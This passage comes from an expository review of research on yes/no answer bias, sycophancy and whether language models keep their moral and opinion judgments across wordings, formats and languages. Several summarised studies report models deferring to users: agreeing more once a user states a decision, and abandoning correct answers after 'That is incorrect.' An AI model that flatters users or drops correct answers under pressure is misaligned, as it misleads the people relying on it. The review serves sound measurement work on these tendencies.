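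A model with no bias can also appear to have one if the mapping changes with the verb. Suppose a model opposes an act 80% of the time and has no lean toward "yes" or "no". If it uses the polarity mapping for "Do you not oppose it?", it says "yes" 80% of the time. If it uses the truth mapping for "Do you not support it?", it also says "yes" 80% of the time, meaning that it doesn't support the act. The yes rates add up to 160%, so b is +0.30. Swapping the two mappings gives −0.30.

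In FAR-6, the lean toward "no" on plain questions became a lean toward "yes" after negative ones in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the opening word relates differently to the sentence, and the arithmetic supports them. The reversal may also help explain where the lean toward "no" comes from. A pure preference for the word "no" would produce extra noes after both kinds of question, whereas a tendency to reject whichever term the question names would reverse under the truth mapping.

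The models seem to differ on this point. Averaged over the six languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 goes from −0.12 on plain questions to −0.17 on negative ones, and Qwen3.8-27B from −0.19 to −0.16. Both still lean toward "no", as they would if they preferred the word itself. Claude Opus 5 goes from −0.10 to −0.01, and GPT-6.1 sol from −0.05 to +0.06. GPT-6 luna moves furthest, from −0.05 to +0.13. Reversing a lean of 0.05 can't produce one of 0.13, so luna probably maps its answers to "yes" and "no" differently depending on the wording, or has a preference for "yes" that appears only after a negation.

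Over all 48 combinations, the average b is −0.04 after negative questions, closer to zero than the −0.11 after plain questions. This difference is not a good reason to use negative questions to correct the no-bias. The average is small partly because positive and negative values cancel, and in almost a third of the replies to negative questions, the opening word contradicts the rest of the sentence.

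## Agreeing with a statement and agreeing with a person

Most of the questions so far gave no sign of what the asker thought. In real conversations, people often make their view plain, and a model may answer "yes" because of it. Sycophancy is agreeing with a view because the user has expressed or implied it. It is easy to mistake for a yes-bias, since both can produce a "yes".

A test on the wallet story can separate the two kinds of agreement. It pairs each of two user opinions, "I think it was wrong" and "I think it was right", with each of two questions, "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?". The table shows two invented models at the extremes. In it, s is the share of answers that call the act wrong, and b is the keying bias.

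| Invented model | User's stated view | "Was it wrong?" | "Was it right?" | s | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | wrong | yes | yes | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always says yes | right | yes | yes | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Always follows the user | wrong | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Always follows the user | right | no | yes | 0 | 0 |

The model that always says "yes" has the largest possible yes-bias but no sycophancy, because its answers don't depend on the user's view. The model that follows the user has no yes-bias, because it says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, but its judgment score drops from 1 to 0 when the user's view changes. So the difference between the two values of s measures sycophancy, and the average of the two values of b measures yes-bias.

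A difference in s doesn't show why the answers changed, though. A user's opinion is also weak evidence about the act, and a model might respond the same way to anyone's opinion. Adding a version in which a stranger holds the view would help, because a larger shift for the user's own view would point to deference.

"Don't you agree that it was wrong?" can trigger both tendencies, because it puts forward a claim and implies that the user believes it. Reversing the claim to "Don't you agree that it was right?" also reverses the implied opinion, so a model that follows the user says "yes" both times and gets a b of +0.5, just like a model that always says "yes". Only plain questions can be used to distinguish the two models. Braun's "Don't you agree" questions have this problem too, in addition to the problem that a negative question can be answered in two ways. Huang and colleagues found a lean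 toward "no" on plain questions, which can't be a reaction to a stated opinion because the user states none.

### Phrases that ask for agreement

In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by substituting a synonym, substituting an antonym, adding an expression that seeks agreement, or adding a stronger expression of that kind. Many of the open and commercial models they tested became more likely to answer "yes" when the wording included an agreement-seeking expression. Antonyms made the answers especially inconsistent. The same group's earlier paper, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (2025), compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after rewording and also found that antonyms tended to make answers less consistent.

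The extra yes answers after agreement-seeking phrases and the inconsistent answers to antonym questions may have different causes. An agreement-seeking phrase hints at what the asker believes without changing the claim. A constant yes-bias would also affect the plain question, so it can't explain the increase. Deference to the asker's implied view could explain it, and so could a learned habit of writing "yes" after such phrases. Swapping in an antonym gives no such hint. Inconsistent answers there could come from a yes-bias, a no-bias, a judgment that neither word applies, or a misread word, and the rate of inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

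### "Right?" and "maybe?"

A tag question is a statement with a short appeal at the end, such as "Coffee is the better choice, right?". In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested how such tags affect 106 models. The prompts were in English and covered 20 everyday decisions, from what to drink in the morning to which job to take. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh asked about both so that a steady preference for one, such as coffee over tea, would cancel out. Parikh told the models to reply only "Yes" or "No".

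He asked about each decision in three wordings. One named only the option in question, one named both options first, and one asked whether the user should go with the option. Each wording had a neutral version, one ending in "right?" and one ending in "maybe?". The table gives the average share of yes answers and the number of models whose share fell or rose significantly when "right?" was added to the neutral question.

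| Neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" | Fell / rose with "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is coffee the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 / 8 of 106 |
| The same, with both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 / 12 of 103 |
| "Should I go with coffee?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 / 0 of 106 |

The confident tag lowered agreement more often than it raised it. On "Is coffee the better choice?", agreement fell most in Claude Opus 4.6 (42 points), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (39) and Claude Fable 5 (32). It fell by 31 in both Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and by 28 in both GPT-6.1 sol and the much older Llama 3.3 70B. It rose most in MythoMax (32), Phi-4 and Nemotron 3 Nano (24 each) and DeepSeek V3.2 (21). The counts in the last column are rough, because when Parikh repeated the neutral and "right?" questions on 91 models, 22 of them crossed the threshold for significance in one direction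 or the other, although the models' ranking hardly changed.

An earlier version of the study covered 45 models and reported a reversal between generations, with older models agreeing more after the tag "right?" and newer ones agreeing less. The reversal also appears in the larger set of models on the wording used in that version, "Is coffee the better choice?" In five of six model families, the tag's effect is zero or positive in the oldest releases and negative in the newest. Among OpenAI's models, for example, it goes from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 sol, though not steadily. The effect is never negative for DeepSeek's models. Within families, the rank correlation between release order and the effect of the tag is −0.50.

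The trend is weaker with other wordings. When the question names both options, the correlation is −0.32, and it shrinks to a statistically unclear −0.13 without the models that answered "yes" to fewer than 10% of the neutral questions. With "Should I go with coffee?" it is −0.11, and old models also agree less after the tag. The reversal therefore seems specific to one wording. Even for that wording, newer models also tend to be more capable, so the trend doesn't show that developers trained them to resist such questions.

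The measured effect of the tag "right?" depends heavily on the neutral question used for comparison. When a change of wording raised a model's neutral yes rate by 10 points, it raised the rate with the tag by only about 6, which made the tag's effect look 4 points more negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo said "yes" to 91% of the neutral questions that named one option, which left little room for an increase, and to 95% with the tag. When the questions named both options, the tag raised its rate from 56% to 85%. Braun's results depended on his neutral question in much the same way.

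### What the tags show about yes-bias

Parikh asked his neutral questions about both options, so they also give a rough measure of keying bias. A model that always prefers one of the two should say "yes" half the time. When the questions named both options, the average was 31%, or 19 points lower, which corresponds to a b of −0.19. As with "right" and "wrong", some models may be sincere in answering "no" to both questions, since neither coffee nor tea has to be better. Parikh also can't tell a "no" from a refusal to choose.

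Within one wording, a model's neutral yes rate barely predicts how it responds to "right?" (the correlation is between -0.2 and 0.2). This is probably the best evidence here that readiness to say "yes" and responsiveness to a hint are separate tendencies, but it is indirect, because the neutral rate doesn't measure yes-bias alone and "right?" is only one kind of hint.

Subtracting the neutral rate removes a constant habit of saying "yes", but not a habit that grows stronger after a tag. To check for that, Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their meanings. MythoMax's rise of 32 points shrank to 4, Phi-4's went from 24 to 6, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 16 to zero. Much of what looked like sycophancy in these models was apparently a readiness to write the word "yes" after a tag. The falls were sturdier. Of 49 models with clearly negative effects, 48 stayed negative.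 (Letters don't remove verdict attachment, the preference for an affirmative verdict itself.)

A model that agrees less after "right?" may still defer to users in other ways. When the user said "I've settled on coffee. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" but rose by 48 after the stated decision. "Correct?" had much the same effect as "right?", so the models seem to respond to the tag construction rather than to the preference it reveals.

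"Maybe?" also got more yes answers than "right?" in nearly every model, by 21 to 30 points on average. Some of the gap comes from meaning, because "Coffee is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might coffee be better?", and a model could sincerely answer "yes" for both drinks. The gap is smallest, but still present, for "Should I go with coffee?", where this reading is less plausible.

Even the 24-point rise isn't a clean measure of sycophancy, because the user always asks about the option they have settled on. There are no questions like "I've settled on tea. Is coffee the better choice?" A model that agrees with the user should answer "no" to that, while a model that is more likely to say "yes" after any mention of a decision should answer "yes". Without such mismatched questions, both models look equally sycophantic. It's also not obvious that agreeing is a fault here, since either drink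 is a reasonable choice and the person has already chosen.

### Opinions in several languages

Most experiments in more than one language have tested for deference without reversing the statement. Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, put 436 two-option questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. They found that the models' opinions differed between languages and that ChatGPT tended to change its opinion to match the questioner's. Neither finding shows whether the deference depends on the language.

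In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. They put each opinion into a prompt that begins "One of my friends thinks that" and asks whether the model agrees, disagrees or is neutral. They then translated the prompts from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish. Agreement varied greatly by language. The table compares English and Arabic, with shares calculated from the published counts.

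| Model | Agrees, English | Agrees, Arabic | Agrees when it takes a side, English | Agrees when it takes a side, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 21% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 45% | 62% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 36% | 15% | 39% |

Claude both agreed and disagreed seven times as often in Arabic as in English. When it took a side, it agreed about equally often in both languages, although the English figure is based on only 25 replies. The difference therefore seems to be that Claude was neutral less often in Arabic. GPT-4o mini is more likely to show a real change in agreement, since it never disagreed in Arabic.

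The prompts attribute the opinion to a friend, so a model that agrees isn't necessarily deferring to the user. There are also no versions that remove the opinion holder or reverse the opinion, so the higher agreement rates in Arabic could reflect sycophancy, acquiescence or a different judgment in that language. Some results suggest different judgments. The opinions that a model accepted only in Chinese were mainly anti-feminist, anti-abortion and pro-atheist, whereas a general habit of agreeing should show up on both sides of an issue.

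The largest of these experiments, reported in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), covers 38 languages. Shah, Singh and colleagues gave six open models prompts in which a user states an opinion and then asks for agreement. In one example, the user praises authoritarian government and continues with "Wouldn't you say". The researchers supplied one reply that agrees and one that doesn't, instead of having the models write their own, and counted a model as sycophantic if it gave the agreeing reply the higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

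Averaged over the six models, the agreeing reply won 27% of the time in 19 languages with plenty of training text and 37% in 14 languages with less. In five languages nearly absent from the instruction-training data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia), it won 48% of the time. Shah and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises sharply in underrepresented languages.

That conclusion may be too strong. A model that understood neither reply would presumably favour the agreeing one about half the time, so a rise from 27% to 48% is roughly what a loss of understanding would produce. Some models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao, which is too high for guessing. But in all three published examples the agreeing reply begins with "Yes", and in the authoritarian one it also repeats more of the user's words, which makes it easier to predict. A preference for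 "yes" or for repetition could add to the rate. Answering "yes" to the question always means agreeing with the user's opinion, so the design can't separate these preferences from deference.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tested models without using the word "yes". They asked three models multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, then challenged each answer in the same language. The four kinds of challenge included "That is incorrect. Please reconsider your answer." and a claim that most people disagree. None of the challenges named another answer. The researchers separated answers that were initially right from those that were wrong, because giving up a correct answer is a different problem from answering incorrectly in the first place.

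On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned its correct answers after 64% of the challenges in English and 10% in Japanese. The figures were 51% and 47% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 26% and 23% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen's gap narrowed to 37 percentage points on a second set of questions. These flips can't come from a preference for "yes", so this is the clearest multilingual evidence on deference. However, they include any changes a model would make if simply asked again, and "That is incorrect" may put less pressure on a model in a language where its translation is more polite. The design also can't show whether Qwen has a yes-bias in either language.

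Shah and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and grouped English and Japanese together as well-resourced languages, for which its average sycophancy rate was 26%. Rates within that group could still differ by as much as 64% and 10% do. The two experiments also measure different kinds of agreement, so Qwen may yield to a challenge much more readily in English than in Japanese without being more likely to endorse an opinion in English.

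## Telling a yes-bias from a judgment or a belief

When a model answers "yes", a researcher can draw three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the model answered yes. A stronger one is that the model made a directional judgment, meaning that its answers favour one side of a question once both wordings are averaged. The strongest is that the model has a substantive belief, meaning a stance that persists when the wording, the answer format and the language change. "Belief" here describes only behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience.

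In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models how strongly they agreed with opposing statements about work. On average, Llama 4 Maverick agreed that a five-day work week benefits organisations more than a four-day week, but it agreed more strongly with the opposite statement. Taken together, its answers favour the four-day week, but a researcher who asked only about the five-day week would have concluded that the model favoured five days.

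A model can also make a directional judgment without holding a matching belief. GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and disagreed less strongly with the reverse. On a scale with degrees of agreement, this counts as a lean toward women. If GPT-5.2 could only answer yes or no, it would presumably say "no" to both and the lean would disappear. Its more persistent stance may be that neither sex makes better managers, in which case the lean toward women misrepresents it.

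### Which side the answers favour

Guey and colleagues covered six workplace topics in 12 languages. The models had to answer "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". A judge model scored each reply from +2 to −2, with 0 for replies that took no position. The researchers reversed the sign of the score for one statement in each pair before averaging, so a constant habit of agreeing cancels out, as it does in the judgment score s.

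Each model answered each statement 30 times in each language, which gives 720 observations per model and topic. The table shows how strongly the models favoured the more popular side. The last column, calculated from the published averages, gives the number of models that on average accepted one statement and rejected its opposite.

| Topic | Side favoured | Strength, lowest to highest model | Accept one statement, reject the other |
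|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of managers | women | 0.18 to 0.51 | 1 of 10 |
| Candidates with an employment gap | perform as well as others | 0.34 to 1.78 | 7 of 10 |
| Hiring by age | older workers | −0.07 to 0.77 | 1 of 10 |
| Productivity | remote work | 0.34 to 0.94 | 10 of 10 |
| Length of the work week | four days | 0.11 to 0.91 | 7 of 10 |
| Finding top candidates | AI-assisted hiring | 0.29 to 1.04 | 10 of 10 |

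On managers and age, nearly all the models rejected both statements and merely rejected one more firmly. Guey and colleagues describe this as a partial endorsement of women and older workers, apparently because they misread their own table. Its column for the second statement already has the sign reversed. For GPT-5.2 on managers, the two columns show −2.00 and +0.98, which average to the overall score of −0.51. The +0.98 therefore means that the model disagreed with the claim about women. (Llama 4 Maverick's overall score on managers doesn't match its two columns and repeats the figure for Mistral Large. It should probably be −0.62, a stronger lean toward women than any in the table.)

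The results on remote work and AI-assisted hiring are better evidence of which way the models lean, because every model leaned the same way under both wordings, though some only slightly. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, averaged only +0.04 on the claim that remote work is more productive, and most of its score comes from rejecting the claim that office work is. On employment gaps, one statement is the exact denial of the other, but three models rejected both on average. A bias towards saying no could explain that, and so could a reluctance to generalise about candidates.

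These results are less general than the 720 observations suggest, because each topic has only one pair of statements and the 30 repetitions changed only the instructions around them. The researchers also followed each statement with a brief justification and made the opposite statement by swapping the two terms. A reason that suits remote work may sound odd when given for office work, so the scores could partly reflect how convincing the reasons were.

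No language reversed the direction on any topic. The largest difference in strength between languages was 0.84, on employment gaps and AI-assisted hiring. Part of that difference may come from how readily models use the word for "strongly" in each language, just as people in different countries use rating scales differently. On the topic of managers, even the direction depends on that word.

The published comparison gives results by language but not by model within each language, so pooling could hide reversals by individual models. MiMo V2 Flash averaged +0.07 on age over the 12 languages, a slight and statistically unclear lean toward younger workers. It must have leaned that way in at least one language, although the pooled scores favour older workers in all 12. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Flash alone account for about half of the pooled lean, so several models with weaker leans could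 reverse in some languages without reversing the pooled result. A reversal is much less likely for GPT-5.2 on employment gaps, where its average of 1.78 is close to the maximum of 2.

### Keeping a judgment in a new answer format

If a judgment is more than a way of using one scale, it should persist when the scale is replaced. Huang and colleagues compared the FAR-6 models' judgment profiles from free sentences with those from lettered statements. The median correlation was 0.92, and a story's score differed by 0.10 on average on a 0-to-1 scale.

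Huang used a wider range of formats in his study of moral dilemmas, though only with English questions. Models rated how acceptable each of the two possible actions was, and he subtracted one rating from the other to get a stance between −1 and +1. He made 24 versions by varying the scale, its direction and the wording, and sent each in a separate request so the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. The spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

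Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and two judge models recorded the course chosen in each reply. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they never recorded opposite choices for those replies. The decisions correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87, and equally well with the yes/no answers after he averaged those answers over both wordings.

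A model with a strong no-bias can still judge the dilemmas much as other models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off said "no" to almost every yes/no question, yet its ratings differed from the average of all the models and settings by only 0.13 per dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models. It did so consistently across the rating versions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to one format.

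Memorization could explain some of this stability. Huang's dilemmas are well known, and he acknowledges that models may have seen them in training. Most of the FAR-6 stories also come from a published set. A model that had learned the usual answer to a familiar dilemma could give that answer in any format without being able to judge an unfamiliar case the same way.

### Keeping a judgment in a new language

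In FAR-6, when models chose between lettered statements, changing the model altered the judgments more than changing the language did. The same model's profiles in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. The average difference per story was 0.10 for the same model and 0.15 for different models.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.81 is small because all the models rank the stories similarly, with cruelty near one end and harmless acts near the other. Even two different models answering in different languages had an average correlation of 0.79, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that a model has carried distinctive judgments from one language to another.

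To look for such judgments, Huang and colleagues removed what the models have in common. They took each model's score for a story and subtracted the story's average across all eight models in the same language, then subtracted the model's own average from what was left to remove its general severity. Suppose that, in German, a model scores a theft 0.9 and a white lie 0.6, while the averages for all models are 0.9 and 0.4 (invented numbers). The first subtraction leaves 0 and +0.2. These average 0.1, so the second leaves −0.1 and +0.1. The model is unusually hard on white lies compared with the other models. If the same is true in Japanese, something specific to the model has carried over between the languages.

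After this step, the same model's profiles in two languages still had an average correlation of 0.56. Different models in the same language had an average correlation of −0.12. This doesn't mean that they held opposing views, because the eight models' departures from their shared average must add up to zero for each story. That constraint alone would produce a correlation of about −0.14 if the departures were equally large and otherwise unrelated.

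Huang and colleagues then compared each of the 48 profiles, one for each model in each language, with the other 47 to find the most similar. For 39 of them, the closest match was the same model in another language. Picking at random would give about 5. Since the subtraction pushes profiles in the same language apart, a fairer baseline is a random pick from the other languages only, which would give 6. Without the subtraction, 25 profiles had the same model as their closest match.

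Some models are much more recognisable across languages than others. After the subtraction, the correlations between languages ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol, from 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna. For some pairs of languages, luna's departures from its peers in one language did not predict its departures in the other.

With free sentences, only 15 of the 48 profiles were closest to the same model. Huang and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that free sentences leave too little detail. In that format, 81% of story scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% for lettered statements, so there were fewer small differences to identify a model by.

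The extra detail in the lettered answers may partly reflect which stories make a model easily swayed by the question's wording. Changing which term the question named made a large difference to 27% of lettered judgments but only 8% of free ones. A model's pattern of susceptibility to wording can be distinctive and stable across languages without being a moral stance. The subtraction also reduced the correlation between free sentences and lettered statements from 0.92 to a median of 0.49, so much of the agreement between formats comes from the ranking that all models share.

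### Clear violations

A model's advantage in resembling itself depends on the kind of story. The table shows the average correlations for lettered statements, before the subtraction.

| Stories | Same model, two languages | Two models, same language |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable acts | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Contested acts | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Clear violations | 0.43 | 0.46 |

On clear violations, the advantage disappears because every model condemned nearly every violation, which bunched the scores together at one end of the scale. A correlation measures whether two profiles rise and fall together, so when the scores barely vary, small chance differences determine much of the result. The models were still consistent across languages. The same model's scores differed by only 0.05 between languages on these stories, less than on any other kind.

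A stance can be persistent without being distinctive, as most people's condemnation of torture is. The models' condemnation of clear violations hardly changes with the language, so by the behavioural definition it is among the best candidates for a belief, but it can't be used to tell one model from another.

### When the language changes the verdict

Other experiments have found much less stability. In a case from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English and sided with them when it judged a Chinese translation.

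To find the source of such changes, Li and colleagues separately varied the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning. Nine models judged 847 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of story authors found at fault by an average of 7.16 percentage points, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.46. For the Chinese collection, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English.

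These are net changes, and individual verdicts changed more often. Switching the reasoning language while keeping the story language fixed reversed about 19% of verdicts. On the Reddit stories, switching the story language reversed roughly as many verdicts as switching the reasoning language did, but its net effect was smaller, so more of its reversals must have gone in opposite directions and cancelled out.

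Li and colleagues stress that the experiment can't show how a model deliberates internally, because the instruction controls only the language of the written reasoning. One version of the instruction also told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", which could prompt it to imitate what it associates with Chinese speakers. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The written reasoning was also about four times shorter in Chinese, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation.

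Li and colleagues conclude that the models become more or less severe but keep their moral priorities. They estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts, and the ranking of these considerations had an average correlation of 0.88 between language conditions. But a habit of answering one way would also produce a uniform shift in severity. If a model tended to answer "not at fault" when reasoning in Chinese, its severity would fall while its priorities stayed in place. The main experiment can't separate that habit from a real change in judgment, because its question was always whether the author was at fault.

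In FAR-6, language had little effect on average severity. In the four languages with the most stories, differences between models accounted for 84% of the variance in average scores from lettered statements. But those models did little or no reasoning before they answered, while the models in the English–Chinese experiment reasoned at length. Both results may be right, in which case judgments that are stable across languages in quick answers could shift when a model reasons at length in a different language.

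### Stable on some questions, split on others

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked whether a multilingual model behaves like one person who speaks several languages or like a crowd of people who each speak one. They used questions from the European Values Study that human translators had translated into eight languages, which avoids most doubts about machine translation. For each question, they combined every order of the five answers with two types of label (letters and numbers) and three prompt endings, which makes 5,760 versions across the eight languages.

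Of more than thirty open models, only seven gave the same answer often enough for further study. Even the most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave its most common answer to only 59% of the versions of a question on average, or 77% when the five answer options were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree. Among the seven, every model trained to follow instructions gave different answers in different languages, but only to certain questions.

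These averages can't establish that a model holds a particular belief, so the results for individual questions are more informative. Labat and colleagues used entropy to measure how much a model's answers varied. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and about 1.58 if it divides its answers equally between agree, neutral and disagree. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.11 on a question about taxes for the environment and 1.56 on one about putting work before leisure. The model therefore took a firm position on environmental taxes but had no position on work and leisure.

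Political questionnaires combine many answers into one position, and that position can change with the language of the questions. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. When the researchers switched from English to Spanish or French, between four and five of the ten possible pairs of models changed order, depending on the language and axis. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average.

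Some of the pairs started close together, so small shifts could reverse their order. The broad pattern remained when the researchers used independent translations, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording and the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore treat the results as measurements that depend on the language and the questionnaire, and don't infer that a model has a separate ideology in each language.

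They also describe contrary findings by Weeber and colleagues (2026), who used 239 statements from voting advice websites in five European languages and found that the models' opinions largely carried over from one language to another. Weeber and colleagues first screened 15 models and kept the six that passed robustness tests. Models that give steady answers in one language may well be steadier across languages too, so the two studies needn't conflict. Testing the excluded models would show how much the screening affected the result.

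Labat and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this kind of instability, including Moore and colleagues (2024), in which models contradicted themselves after researchers paraphrased or negated a statement. In the newer evidence, contradictions are rare on clear moral violations but common on some survey questions and in rankings of models by ideology.

### From stable answers to belief

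Critics of such tests argue that a model forced to choose between "agree" and "disagree" can appear to have an opinion when it has none, as a person would if made to name a favourite among five unfamiliar paintings. Labat and colleagues summarise this objection from Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that the option a model picks doesn't always match what it writes when it can answer freely.

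The objection is convincing where answers depend on the format, as with Llama-3.1-70B on work and leisure, but weaker where free and forced answers agree. The FAR-6 models usually took a side even when they could answer in free sentences, and these judgments largely matched their lettered choices. Still, the prompts called for a verdict, and Huang's presented both courses of action and required a decision. These results show how a model answers when asked to judge, but not whether it would raise the moral issue unprompted.

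Stable answers across languages could also have more than one explanation. Huang and colleagues warn that recognising a model across languages is "not evidence of a language-free internal state". A model might store one judgment and express it in German or Japanese, or it might have learned separate German and Japanese habits that agree because similar texts exist in both languages and the same developer trained its responses in both. Either could produce the same profile, so testing more stories would not distinguish them.

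Looking inside the models could help tell a yes-bias from a judgment or a belief, but researchers disagree about how models represent even plain facts. According to Labat and colleagues' review, some studies conclude that a model first represents a fact in an abstract form shared by all its languages, which its later layers translate into words. Others find that languages share only the representations of individual words, or that a model memorises facts in patterns specific to each language.

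*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) reports representations of seven human values across 16 languages in three families of models, and reports that manipulating a model's value alignment across languages is feasible. This makes it plausible that models handle values with mechanisms shared across languages. But a model can represent a value without having a stance on it, because it needs some representation of fairness whether it calls an act fair or unfair.

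To show that a model has a stance, researchers would need to find an internal signal that tracks whether the model treats a claim as true. The signal should stay the same when they translate "The act was wrong" into Japanese and reverse when they change it to "The act was not wrong". If it stayed the same in both cases, it might only be tracking the word "wrong" or its Japanese equivalent. Researchers would also have to alter the signal and see whether the model's answers changed, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Moral claims are harder to test than factual ones because they have no answer key, so researchers can only compare the signal with the model's own answers or people's opinions.

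Some philosophers define a belief as a pattern of dispositions to speak and act in certain ways, so they count stable answers as part of the belief itself. Others require an internal representation that causes the behaviour, so they treat stable answers as only indirect evidence of a belief. The behavioural definition used here is closer to the dispositional view, but it covers only answers to questions.

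Requiring a model to answer identically in every language would be too strict a test on either view. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilingual people made different moral judgments in a foreign language, often giving more weight to overall outcomes, yet few would conclude that they have no moral beliefs. A model whose severity changes by seven points between languages may likewise have a stance that language influences. This is less plausible for a model that reverses its verdict on the same story, unless the story was nearly balanced.

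People also usually expect a belief to affect what its holder does, not just how it answers questions. Guey and colleagues say that their scores measure how a model responds to a statement, not how it would behave when screening applicants. They cite a study by Rozado in which all 22 models tested favoured candidates with female names across 70 professions. If those models would also deny that women make better managers, as nearly all of the models in BiasLab did, their answers and their choices would suggest different beliefs. Asking more questions, in any number of languages, wouldn't settle which belief to attribute to them.

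## Possible causes and ways to correct for the bias

A language model could lean toward "yes" or "no" for several reasons, and each predicts a different pattern across languages.

| Possible cause | Where the lean should appear | How it should vary between languages |
|---|---|---|
| One answer word is more common in the training text | Before any training on human ratings, and only when the model answers with that word | With how often the local word follows questions of that form |
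| Raters preferred one kind of reply | Only after that training | Strongest in the languages of most of the rated replies |
| Caution when knowledge is missing | On questions the model can't answer, toward "no" | Larger in languages in which the model knows less |
| Weak command of a language | On questions the model only half understands | No direction of its own, but other preferences show more |

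These causes can act together, and training in one language may spill over into others, so a real pattern may match no single row.

### Do models copy the frequency of "yes"?

Children often say "yes" too readily to adults' questions. They may want to please the adult, or they may hear "yes" more often than "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used models to distinguish between these explanations. They reasoned that models learn only from patterns in text, so if the frequency of "yes" produces the human yes-bias, models should have it too.

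They tested 16 open models from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Half were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other half were the same models after training to follow instructions. One dataset had 2,100 questions about general knowledge, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?". The other had 2,056 questions about a short context, such as whether Chao is helping or hindering Yan by making Yan's job easier. "Yes" was correct for half the questions in each dataset. They measured bias as the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers, divided by the number of questions. This measure runs from −1 to +1, twice the scale of b.

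Models from the same family leaned the same way on a given dataset and prompt, but the direction changed between datasets. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned toward "yes" on general knowledge. On the context questions, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no", while Falcon still leaned toward "yes". Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the direction of Falcon's bias on the context questions and of MPT's on general knowledge. It also reduced the bias in every family except MPT.

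Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human yes-bias is probably social, since models don't share it. The inference is weak. People may have the bias because they hear "yes" more often than "no", but Bhatt and Ivanova didn't count how often each follows questions in the training text, so the models may never have seen that imbalance. Web text also differs from what a child hears. Even ruling out frequency wouldn't establish a social cause, because people may also say yes to save effort, an explanation that Krosnick's evidence favours.

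Their results do count against the idea that simple word frequency explains the models' own bias, since a fixed preference for a common word shouldn't change direction between datasets. They also measured how probable each model found "Yes" and "No" at the start of an empty text, and subtracted this preference from its answers. If the general frequency of the words caused the bias, the subtraction should have removed it. It removed 56% of the average bias in one of the four combinations of dataset and prompt, and reversed the average bias in the other three. A model could still have learned how often "yes" follows particular kinds of question, which an empty text wouldn't reveal.

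### Before or after training on human ratings

The instruction-trained models were less biased than their base versions, by an average of 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the dataset and prompt. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 12 newer models, which leaned moderately toward "no". Instruction training therefore can't be the main source of the bias in these models.

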